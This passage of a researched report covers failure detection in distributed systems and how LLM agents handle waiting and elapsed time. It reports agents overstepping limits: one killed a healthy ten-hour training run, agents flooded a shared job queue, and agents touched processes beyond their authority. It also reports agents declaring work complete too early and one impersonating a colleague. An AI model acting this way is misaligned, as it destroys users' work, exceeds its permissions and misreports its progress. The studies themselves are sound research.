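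| Liveness | Has it failed in a way that needs a restart? | Kills it, and usually starts it again |

Kubernetes doesn't run the liveness and readiness probes until the startup probe succeeds. By default, it then checks every 10 seconds, allows 1 second for a reply and acts after three failures in a row. With these settings, Kubernetes can restart a program after about half a minute without a response to its liveness probe. The Kubernetes documentation describes a common setup in which both probes use the same check, but the liveness probe has a higher failure limit. A program that stops responding first stops receiving requests, and has time to recover before Kubernetes kills it.

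For a program that runs a migration while starting, the Kubernetes manual suggests a startup probe. With a check every 10 seconds, the probe must tolerate 150 failures to allow the migration 25 minutes, and Kubernetes would still kill the 10% of healthy runs that take longer. Allowing two hours means tolerating 720 failures. A readiness probe may suit the migration better, because its failures show an observer that the program isn't ready but don't cause Kubernetes to kill it.

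What a probe can detect depends on the check it runs. One available check passes if the program accepts a network connection, even if it closes the connection immediately, so a program with a deadlocked migration could pass indefinitely. A check that tests too much can cause unnecessary restarts. The manual recommends using the liveness probe to test a program's own health and the readiness probe to test the services it depends on. If the liveness probe also tested the database, a slow database could lead Kubernetes to restart every healthy program waiting for it.

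## What goes wrong when a live process is treated as dead?

When an observer mistakes a live process for a dead one and starts a replacement, the original may keep running, so that two processes do a job meant for one. The retry or restart also adds work to a system that may be slow because it is already overloaded.

### A lock that expires while its holder is paused

If an agent wrongly decides that a remote migration has died and starts it again elsewhere, two migrations write to the same tables. The usual protection is a lock, which a process must acquire before it touches the data and which only one process can hold at a time. A process that crashed while holding a lock would keep it forever, so many systems use a *lease*, which is a lock that expires after a limited period.

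When a lease runs out, its holder may still be alive. Kleppmann (2016) describes what can happen when two programs update the same file:

1. Client 1 acquires the lease and reads the file.
2. Client 1 pauses, for example while its software frees unused memory.
3. The lease expires during the pause.
4. Client 2 acquires the lease, changes the file and saves it.
5. Client 1 resumes as if no time had passed and saves its own version, which wipes out client 2's changes.

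The database HBase used to have this fault. Pauses to free memory are normally short, but some have lasted several minutes. Client 1 can't prevent the fault by checking the lease just before it saves, because the pause may come between the check and the save. Even if a client never pauses, the network can delay its save. In one incident at GitHub, the network delivered data about 90 seconds after it was sent.

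Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing token*, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lease. Client 1 gets 33 and client 2 gets 34, and each includes its number in every write. Once the storage server has processed a write numbered 34, it rejects any write numbered 33. etcd, a data store that many systems use for locks, comes with a small demonstration of the fault and the solution.

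The server can reject 33 only after it has received 34, so client 2 should send its number when it first reads the file. Otherwise, client 1's late write could arrive between client 2's read and save, and client 2 would overwrite a change it had never read.

Fencing works only if the system receiving the writes checks their numbers, which an email server, for example, normally doesn't do. The lock service must also supply numbers that always increase. Kleppmann criticizes Redlock, which locks using several Redis servers, partly because it has no way to generate such numbers. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by the criticism.

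Not every lock needs this much protection. An occasional failure wastes only a little computing time if the lock just saves a program from repeating a calculation, but a single failure can corrupt the data if the lock stops two migrations from running at the same time.

### The slow process behind Amazon's 2025 outage

A late write over newer data started a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the addresses that programs should use to reach the database. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans. On the night of October 19, two of the copies got in each other's way:

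1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
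5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address in that entry disappeared with it.

Programs could no longer find the database, and the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours.

The clean-up deleted old plans as if no Enactor could still be applying one. This had the same effect as declaring the slow Enactor dead, though no component had done so. Like Kleppmann's check before saving, the initial check failed because a delay came between the check and the write. If the address service had compared plan numbers at every write, as with a fencing token, it would have rejected the old plan. AWS turned off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

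### Retrying an action that has already happened

A single agent can also do a job twice. Suppose it sends a request to refund a customer £40, the payment server makes the refund, and the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If it tries again, the customer may receive £80.

An *idempotency key* prevents this. It is a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The server records the key of each request it carries out and doesn't repeat the action if the same key comes in again.

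*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period in which it occurs. A retry in the next period or by a replacement agent would therefore get a new key, and the server would refund the customer again. Two genuine refunds of £40 to the same customer in one period would get the same key, so the server would make only one. The harness can avoid both problems by creating one key for each intended action and passing it on to any replacement agent.

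When a server doesn't support idempotency keys, the agent can check whether the action took effect before trying again. Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice.

The simulator sometimes carried out an action but reported a timeout. It also completed some actions only partly, delayed when results became visible, and introduced conflicting changes. The basic agent had instructions to retry immediately, without checking or using idempotency keys. The other agent had a wrapper around its tools that checked the result after any ambiguous reply. The wrapper retried only if the check showed that the action hadn't happened, and then at most once, with the same key. Each agent did each task 25 times at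 each of three fault levels, for 300 runs.

| Task | Chance of a false timeout | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, check first | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 5% | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | 20% | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | 35% | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | 5% | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
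| Invoice | 20% | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | 35% | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first reduced duplicates in all six rows, although with so few runs the difference is statistically significant in only four. Success rates alone can mislead. On the invoice task at the highest fault level, the basic agent succeeded in 96% of runs but created duplicates in 76%.

A separate test on the customer task compared three policies. Retrying immediately succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking and then retrying if necessary in about 72%, and checking without ever retrying in about 80%. Their duplicate rates were 42%, 28% and 20%, respectively. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also cause a duplicate or a new fault.

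A check can be wrong if the result isn't visible yet, so the wrapper allows a third answer, "unknown", which makes it wait instead of retrying. A check must also cover the whole result, because an invoice may exist but lack its amount. Mansoor and colleagues wrote the checks for their two tasks by hand, and an agent with many tools would need many more. They told the basic agent to retry blindly, so the experiment measures the value of checking, not how often agents would retry blindly on their own.

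### Killing the suspect to make the suspicion true

An observer can also avoid having two actors by killing the suspect before starting a replacement. The crude version, which engineers call STONITH ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head"), shuts down the whole machine. *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes a more selective version for data centers.

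Falcon places monitors in the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. Each uses local information. For example, a program that has disappeared from the operating system's process list is certainly dead. If the evidence of a failure is inconclusive, the monitor kills the part it is watching and confirms the kill before reporting a failure. A five-minute timeout covers failures that the monitors miss. When it expires, Falcon tries to kill the application, then the operating system, then the machine, moving to the next only if the previous kill fails.

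A version of Falcon that reported failures without killing anything detected them in a median of 0.08 to 0.37 seconds, while timeout-based detectors took several seconds. Leners and colleagues also tested the full version under seven kinds of heavy load or delay that were not failures. It correctly left the target alone in five. In the other two, it killed a working operating system when virtual machines competed for memory, and it cut off a working machine in 4 of 15 runs with a flood of network traffic.

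Falcon avoids many such mistakes by giving an application a tenth of a second of processor time, rather than elapsed time, to respond to its monitor. A program therefore doesn't become a suspect just because it is waiting for its turn on a busy machine.

If a network split cuts Falcon off from a machine, Falcon can't kill it and reports nothing until the connection returns, because the machine might still be working. Killing a process also doesn't stop requests it has already sent. A write delayed in the network for 90 seconds can arrive after its sender has died, so fencing is still useful.

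### How retries multiply

Even a retry that can't cause a duplicate adds load. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a web page sends requests to a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. The page and the two servers each make up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded and every attempt fails, one user click produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. An agent that runs the failing command four times raises the total to 256.

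The multiplication is hard to notice in normal operation. If each attempt on the database fails independently with probability p, one click causes an average of (1 − p⁶⁴) ÷ (1 − p) attempts:

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts per click |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries thus add little load while the database is healthy and the most when it is least able to cope.

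Retries can also keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. A *metastable failure* begins with a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and continues because of a sustaining effect, such as retries.

For example, a server might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. Clients wait one second for a reply and make up to four attempts. The server works through its queue in order, including requests whose senders have given up. If a short burst leaves 2,000 requests in the queue, every new request waits about two seconds, so its sender times out and tries again. The load soon rises to 4 × 700 = 2,800 requests a second. The server is then working at full capacity, but every reply comes too late to be useful.

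The failure continues after the burst ends because the normal 700 requests a second are enough to sustain it. If nothing else changes, the queue can't shrink until users send fewer than 250 requests a second. At the same level of demand, the server can therefore run normally or remain stuck, depending on what happened earlier.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues) searched public incident reports for failures of this kind. Slides by Huang (2022) describe 21 found among more than 600 reports. Retries helped to sustain over half of them, and the outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. Serious incidents are more likely to be reported publicly, so these figures don't show how often retries cause smaller problems. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to find the conditions that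 make a service vulnerable, before a real burst triggers a failure.

### Restarts that overload the survivors

Restarting a slow server removes its capacity until it is running again. Suppose ten copies of a program can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850. One responds too slowly to its liveness probe, so Kubernetes restarts it, and the load on each of the others rises from 85 to 94. If this makes a second copy fail its probe, the remaining eight receive 106 each, which is more than they can handle. Red Hat describes this kind of spiral as a risk of setting the probe's failure limit too low, and the Kubernetes manual warns that badly configured liveness probes can cause cascading failures.

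A restarted server may also be slower than before, because many programs keep frequently used data in memory, in a *cache*, and a new copy starts with an empty one. According to Google, a small drop in traffic may not end a spiral of overload and restarts. If a service that could handle 10,000 requests a second has only 10% of its servers healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the others can recover.

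GitHub, which hosts software projects, had an outage of this kind in September 2012. A database migration put more load on the main database than GitHub's engineers had seen before, and the database failed its health checks (GitHub, 2012). The software that managed GitHub's three database servers stopped the database and made another server the main one. The new main database had an empty cache, so it slowed down under the site's traffic and failed its health checks too. The software then switched back to the first server.

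An engineer ended the cycle by turning off all health checks and automatic changes of role. The site gradually recovered as the cache filled. But the pause in automation had prevented a standby database from switching to the correct source of updates, and the next morning that database was returning wrong results.

When the engineer tried to turn automation back on, the managing software crashed and the servers split into a group of two and a single server. They were supposed to act only when a majority agreed, but both sides tried to choose a main database. The single server, whose data was out of date, took over at 8:19 a.m., and engineers shut it down at 8:26. In those seven minutes, its record numbers stopped matching those in another data store, and people without permission could access 16 private repositories. Over the two days, the service was down for one hour and 46 minutes and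 performed poorly for another hour.

The first failover, prompted by a false suspicion, led to both kinds of harm. GitHub's engineers wrote that anyone on their team would have refused to make these role changes if asked. They decided that from then on only a person could start a failover of the main database. Matsunobu, who wrote a widely used failover tool, commented in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care* (2012) that a database with too many connections shouldn't trigger an automatic failover, and that software shouldn't repeat a failover.

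The AWS outage of 2025 also continued long after engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses. A system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to regularly renew a lease on each one. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so many leases had expired. An expired lease only kept a server from receiving new virtual machines, so those already running continued to work.

Once DynamoDB was back, the managing system tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the system stopped making progress. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the system's machines, which cleared the queues. The leases were restored about three hours after DynamoDB recovered. Restarting helped here because the queue itself was the obstacle and the engineers had first reduced the flow of new work.

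The delays then affected Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. Health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next. The load balancers repeatedly removed it from service and put it back. This overloaded the health-check system, which delayed more checks and led to automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Failed checks also shut down some of the machines used by Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, while Amazon was still having trouble starting replacements.

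Engineers stopped the automatic failovers at 9:36 a.m., which returned the healthy equipment to service. They turned automatic failover back on that afternoon. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks. GitHub had responded by requiring a person's approval for each failover. A cap suits a large group of interchangeable machines, where losing a few does little harm, but it would not have helped GitHub, where a single mistaken failover could disrupt the whole site.

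### Backoff, jitter, budgets and circuit breakers

Engineers can limit the load from retries in several ways, which have very different effects in the example of the server that receives 700 requests a second.

With *exponential backoff*, a client waits longer before each retry, as TCP does when it doubles its timeout. This reduces the load from a single client, but if 700 new requests arrive every second from different users, each can still lead to four attempts. Backoff delays the extra attempts by a few seconds, and then the load reaches 2,800 attempts per second, the same as without backoff.

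Backoff can also synchronize clients. If a brief network fault interrupts a thousand clients at once, they all retry after one second and again two seconds later. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) therefore recommends *jitter*, a random change to each waiting time. Jitter spreads the retries over a longer period but doesn't reduce their number, so the server remains overloaded if the total is more than it can handle.

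A *retry budget* does limit the total. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a version in Amazon's programming tools in which retries use up a store of tokens and successful requests replenish it. If a retry uses one token and a success adds a tenth of a token, clients can't keep retrying at more than 10% of the rate of successes. When every request fails, they soon run out of tokens and send only first attempts. The load in the example then falls to 700 requests a second, and the server can clear its queue.

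A retry budget blocks useful retries as well as useless ones once it runs out, so some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. The budget also limits only the program that keeps the count. Google suggests a limit such as 60 retries a minute for each process, but a thousand processes with that limit could together send 1,000 retries a second. An agent that launches a new script for each attempt may start with a full budget every time.

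A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests to a service once too many have failed. After a pause, it allows a trial request and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. This gives an overloaded server time to recover, but it can also cut off a service that hasn't failed. If a database spreads its records over ten machines and one fails, a breaker for the whole database may also block requests to the nine that work. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) discusses a suggestion from readers that the breaker block only retries, so that first attempts always go through.

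If users send 1,200 new requests a second to a server that can handle 1,000, no retry policy will let it keep up. The server has to reject some requests quickly, or its owners have to add capacity. Waiting a random time before retrying also doesn't make the retry safe, because the agent could still issue the same refund twice.

### Agents that flood a shared queue

Agents can produce this kind of overload on their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents with no other way to coordinate were asked to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. They soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs accepted. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

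That is about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. A single program sending 30 requests a second would need more than 22 hours to send the total. The agents were competing for capacity, and the experiment doesn't show that they mistook a busy queue for a dead one. But the effect on the queue is the same as when clients retry too soon, and each agent had a reason to continue as long as the others did.

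Anthropic attributes such failures partly to agents behaving alike when they run on the same model. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on shared code. Random delays, known as jitter, can vary when such agents send requests, but if one agent decides to poll 30 times a second, the others probably will too.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that this may work only if their instructions and the underlying model incline them to cooperate. A limit enforced by the queue wouldn't depend on their cooperation. If the queue accepted one request from each agent every ten seconds and rejected the rest using little compute, an agent polling 30 times a second would get 1 request in 300 through.

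## How well do LLM agents judge elapsed time and wait?

In controlled tests, agents judge elapsed time poorly and often stop watching for an event before it happens. How often they stop early depends on the tools they have for waiting. The tests provide less evidence about whether agents kill healthy processes, because most gave the agent nothing to kill. In practice, the harness also ends many waits without the model deciding to, and some agents make the opposite mistake of waiting far too long.

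### Estimating how long a task takes

An agent that starts a migration needs a rough idea of how long it will take. Garikaparthi tested a related skill, whether a model can predict how long its own work will take. Four models estimated the time for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, before doing it.

| Model | Median estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation between estimates and actual times |
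|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave estimates that would suit a person, often predicting tens of seconds or minutes for work that took them less than ten seconds. The two small open models came closer on average, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times, so this was probably luck.

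The models also had to say which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task labeled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in 2 of these, and Garikaparthi concludes that models judge how long a task will take by how hard it is. The evidence for this is weak, since the other three models got 5 or 6 of the 11 right, about what they would get by guessing.

Models' estimates were no better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for work that had taken 8 seconds. But after longer tasks with several steps and tools, it estimated 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes.

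Because the errors go in both directions, a poor sense of time doesn't always make an agent impatient. An agent may give up too soon if it thinks 42 seconds have passed when only 8 have, or wait too long if it mistakes ten minutes for 30 seconds. In these tests, the models judged how long their own work took and had no clock. An agent can calculate the elapsed time if its harness gives it the start and current times and it uses them.

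### Whether agents use timestamps

Suppose an agent has read a migration's row counter, and the user later asks how far along the migration is. After five seconds, the old reading is good enough, but after an hour the agent should check again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions like this in 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock prices that change every second.

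Each test conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer either from earlier information or by calling a tool again. Each conversation had three versions that differed only in how much time had passed before the last question. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each version, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

A model's score is the average of two percentages: how often it called a tool when people thought it should, and how often it refrained when they thought it should refrain. A model that always or never calls a tool therefore scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them.

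Timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people thought the old information was good enough. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, perhaps because they used the number of messages to judge how much time had passed. Cheng and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of the texts.

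When a job such as a migration produces no output, an agent with this weakness may rely on an old reading and report that the job is stuck when it has since progressed, or it may keep checking before anything could have changed.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, but did little for most others. Training on the human judgments greatly improved the open models Cheng and colleagues tried, which had at most 8 billion parameters, so models can learn to use timestamps better. However, the conversations were scripted and the scores measure agreement with people's preferences, so the results don't show how well these models would handle a real wait.

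### Learning a delay from feedback

An agent that repeats a job can learn how long the job usually takes. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three simulated Kubernetes operations that took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The agent could sleep for as long as it chose or check whether the operation had finished. Before each new attempt, it received a summary of the previous one, including the number of checks and the total time. The test lasted 12 rounds.

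The score penalizes both extra checks and unnecessary waiting:

number of checks × e^(time between completion and its discovery ÷ time the operation took).

Lower scores are better. If an operation takes 45 seconds, an agent that sleeps for a minute and then checks once scores about 1.4. An agent that checks every 5 seconds notices immediately when the operation finishes, but scores 9.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them as they received feedback. GPT-5.1 chose suitable waits from the start. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which happened to work well for these operations but would not help it choose a wait for a two-hour migration.

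This is only weak evidence that agents are patient, because the prompt warned them that checking too early would cause "serious accidents" and told them to start with a cautious estimate and gradually reduce it. Every operation also finished, usually in about a minute or less, so the agents never had to decide whether a long silence meant an operation had hung.

She and colleagues argue that a language model has an advantage over a formula that averages past durations because it can use the details of a command. For example, it may predict that a large software package will take longer to download than a small one. This could help with one-off jobs, whose duration often depends on the input. But each simulated operation always used the same command, so the experiment didn't test whether models can adjust for a larger input.

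### Watching for an event

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep watching until something happens. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock-trading site. In one task, the agent has to report when three more emails have arrived in the junk folder. A script changes the website over ten minutes, and the agent can't make the event happen sooner. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it doesn't report back before time runs out.

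The researchers compared two ways of waiting. With a plain sleep tool, the model chooses how many seconds to pause and then looks at the page again. With the other tool, it describes a condition and sets a maximum wait. Once a second, the tool compares the page's text with an earlier copy, and when something new appears, it has a language model check whether the condition is met. The agent's own conversation doesn't grow during the wait.

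GPT-5.4, set to reason only briefly, had these results:

| | Sleep tool | Tool that waits for a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Passed when the event never happened (20 tasks) | 14 | 19 |
| Passed when it only had to watch and report (38 tasks) | 29 | 35 |
| Passed when it also had to act on the site (42 tasks) | 25 | 21 |
| Passed overall (100 tasks) | 68 | 75 |
| Median tool calls | 19.5 | 6 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
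| Median delay before responding to the event | 42 s | 52 s |

The overall difference of seven tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is large. The condition tool did worse on tasks that required action, perhaps because it monitors only the current page. Some of these tasks required the agent to open each conversation to find a new attachment, which wouldn't appear on the monitored page.

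With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or didn't pause at all. In some runs it stopped early even though it recognized that the event hadn't happened. For example, when asked to keep watching the chats for a message mentioning the user, it reported that it had checked and found none, as if the user had asked only about the messages already there.

The researchers then slowed the websites down so that tasks could take up to 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 passed 56 tasks with the sleep tool and 69 with the condition tool. The median cost was $4.65 with the sleep tool and $0.48 with the condition tool. Most failures with the sleep tool happened because the agent gave up before the event. Agents with the condition tool were slightly more likely to miss an event and keep watching until time ran out.

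Longer tasks may be harder partly because each check gives the agent another chance to quit. If an agent has a 1% chance of quitting at each check, it gets through 20 checks 82% of the time, but 80 checks only 45% of the time. Maldaner and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The growing conversation may also make the agent lose track of what it is waiting for.

The choice of tool made little difference to how many tasks the two weaker models passed. GPT-4o passed 46 with sleep and 48 with the condition tool, and Qwen 3.5 9B passed 49 and 48. With sleep, GPT-4o passed all 20 tasks in which nothing happened, six more than GPT-5.4. An agent that never notices anything would also pass all 20, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o was more patient. It passed only 14% of the tasks that required action.

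The tasks in *SentinelBench* gave agents no running job to kill, so agents that gave up only stopped watching. The benchmark is good evidence that GPT-5.4 gives up too soon when it has a plain sleep tool, but only indirect evidence that it would kill a slow job. An agent that stops watching a migration may give the user a misleading report, but the migration can still finish if the harness leaves it running.

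Maldaner and colleagues also cite Gaia2, an earlier benchmark that simulates smartphone apps. GPT-5 solved 42.1% of all Gaia2's tasks but none of those that depended on timing. The best model on the timing tasks scored 8.5%. An agent can fail these tasks by acting too late as well as too early, so the scores don't measure impatience alone.

### An agent that killed a ten-hour training run

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent killed a working process. The benchmark consists of 20 AI research tasks, many of which involve training a model for hours. Agents can run commands in the background, read the output later and sleep in between.

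In this case, training would have taken about 10 hours, and the agent had about 21 hours left. The agent noted that training was very slow and that it had limited time, so it considered a simpler approach that might train faster. It then killed the training run, which led to a worse result.

This was a premature intervention but apparently not a false suspicion, because the agent knew the training was working and wanted a faster process. Comparing the estimated finishing time with the time left would have prevented this mistake, but a better test for hangs would not have.

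The designers had evidently anticipated the problem, because the agent's instructions already called for that comparison. The agent was supposed to time a few training steps, estimate how long the rest would take, and kill the run only if it would exceed the remaining time. The instructions also included "Be PATIENT" and "Do not be afraid of sleeping during training." A separate prompt, used to summarize the agent's earlier work, included a sample note warning that some software takes about five minutes to start and shouldn't be killed prematurely.

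Wu and colleagues don't report how often agents killed healthy runs, so this case shows only that agents can kill them despite such instructions. Other agents might have killed more runs without the instructions.

The benchmark also shows that models can behave differently in the same harness. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly stopped acting while training ran, but GPT-5 went into a rapid loop once training began, which led to early termination. On tasks that required designing a reward for training, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11.6 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 0. However, these tasks also need skills other than waiting, and on another type of task GPT-5 scored 60 to Claude's 37.

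### Stopping with time to spare

Agents also end their work early when they aren't waiting for anything. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined runs on AutoLab, a benchmark that gives agents a time budget. The agent itself ended 65.6% of runs, and the median such run had used only 32% of its budget. The agent claimed to have finished in 86.7% of these runs and mentioned time in only 3.4%.

Agents usually stopped soon after submitting work for grading, which is different from losing patience with a silent process, so the 65.6% shouldn't count as a rate of premature intervention. A more relevant finding is that only 10.1% of runs included any check of the clock. An agent that doesn't check may not know whether it has time to let a slow job finish.

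Pressing agents to continue can cause other problems. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that agents declared their sessions complete too early and launched large batches of scoring runs to "use the budget", which took up memory faster than they released it. The designers blocked such batches and told restarted agents that only an exhausted budget was a legitimate reason to stop. An agent that follows this instruction will stay active, but it may still not wait for a job to finish.

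### When the harness ends the wait

The fact that a job stopped after ten minutes is not enough to show that the model was impatient. In the *InnovatorBench* case, the record contains the model's own command to kill the training. In many other cases, the harness stopped the job, and the model may have had no chance to choose a longer wait.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on software for supercomputers. Sixteen agents shared one language model, Gemma 4, on a single graphics processor. By default, the harness gave up if the model sent nothing for 120 seconds. So many requests were queuing that this limit aborted most of the agents' first turns in one run, even though the model was slow and had not failed. At the busiest point, one request waited 670 seconds for its reply, and Metere raised the limit to 900 seconds.

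*The Last Human-Written Paper* found that a default scoring limit of 300 seconds was too short for several tasks. One set of tests took about two hours. The harness enforced the limit, so the model could not have solved the problem by waiting longer.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar problems, though their reports don't show how common these are. In the forum thread *Agents being stopped and falsely attributed to me*, the company confirmed that Cursor cut off ordinary commands after about 10 minutes and reported this as "user aborted". This is worse than a plain timeout message because an agent may conclude that a person wanted the command to stop. In a test version, one user got commands to run for more than 15 minutes by telling the agent to ask for a longer limit.

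In an earlier report, *Cursor must not decide when to time-out and stop terminal commands*, a user of a July 2025 version saw Cursor send Ctrl-C, the keystroke that interrupts a command, to long-running tests. The agent then said that something had interrupted the command and ran it again. According to the user, this happened with every model, which suggests that the harness caused the interruptions.

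A harness can also end a run because the model replies without calling a tool. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how agent frameworks decide that a run is over, and found that several, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, treat such a reply as the final answer. If an agent writes, "The migration is still running, so I'll check again in ten minutes," but doesn't call a tool, the harness ends the run.

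Even the final answer in a run's record may not come from the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined records of failed runs that other researchers had collected to study which agent in a team causes a failure. In one part of the collection, 26 of 58 runs (45%) ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. The harness printed a final answer in 25 of these, though no agent had produced one. In 21 of those 25, the people who labeled the runs blamed an agent other than the one whose request was rejected.

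These runs ended for reasons other than a timeout. The collection contains only failures, so 45% is not the share of all runs that harnesses cut short. But the finding shows how easily people can mistake a harness's action for a model's. Any estimate of how often agents give up too soon should exclude runs that a harness ended.

The opposite confusion is also possible, because a model may lack information about what the harness has done with its job. Yang and colleagues found that some background commands started under Codex CLI finished after the session ended, although the agent had described their state as "unknown".

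Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the harness by changing one at a time. Maldaner and colleagues used GPT-5.4 throughout and changed only the waiting tool, so the tenfold difference in cost on long tasks comes from the tool. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in the same harness, so the models account for the difference in behavior during training.

### Agents that wait too long

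Some agents wait for something that will never happen. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Checking the recipient's name could have revealed the mistake.

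An agent can also mistake a stuck terminal for a slow program. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck for 82 minutes while the terminal kept showing the same line of code. The agent first assumed that an earlier script was slow and waited for it. Later it pressed Ctrl-C several times and tried other keystrokes to get the terminal back, but the screen didn't change. This was good evidence that the terminal itself was the problem, and opening a new one might have saved much of the time.

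Metere's agents encountered both this error and the opposite one. Two of them ran awk, a text-processing program, without naming a file for it to read, so awk waited for typed input that never came. The agents had already finished their replies, but the harness kept running as long as the command did, which kept one agent running for 941 seconds and the other for 1,461. Metere changed the harness to end any remaining background commands when a run finishes. This fixes the awk problem, but it would also kill a healthy migration that an agent had left running.

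Agents can also repeat an action forever. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool without any effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and a quarter of the loops were retries. One program asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the answer, with no limit on the number of tries.

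These 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total, but the search may have missed others. Hou and colleagues also examined code rather than actual runs, so their work shows that endless loops can occur but not how often they do. The loops come from a missing limit in the program, so a model with a better sense of time wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

The newest model in the controlled tests described here is GPT-5.4, but *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) includes a case with GPT-6 Luna. The model had to run five commands in a fixed order on a group of servers and save the output to a log, but it sent all five at once. The first command stopped to ask for confirmation, and the program received the later commands as typed input. The log then recorded the operations in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna finished that part of the task without reading the output, so it never noticed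 that the first command had been waiting for an answer.

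## Have LLM agents killed or overridden processes they should have left alone?

LLM agents have done this several times, but in most of the documented cases the agent stopped something that belonged to someone else, or far more than the task required, rather than mistaking a slow process for a failed one. These are *scope errors*, in which an agent acts on processes it had no authority or no reason to touch. In a *timing error*, an agent intervenes too early because it misjudged how long to wait. Waiting longer would prevent a timing error but not a scope error.

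### A hung shell and a command to kill everything

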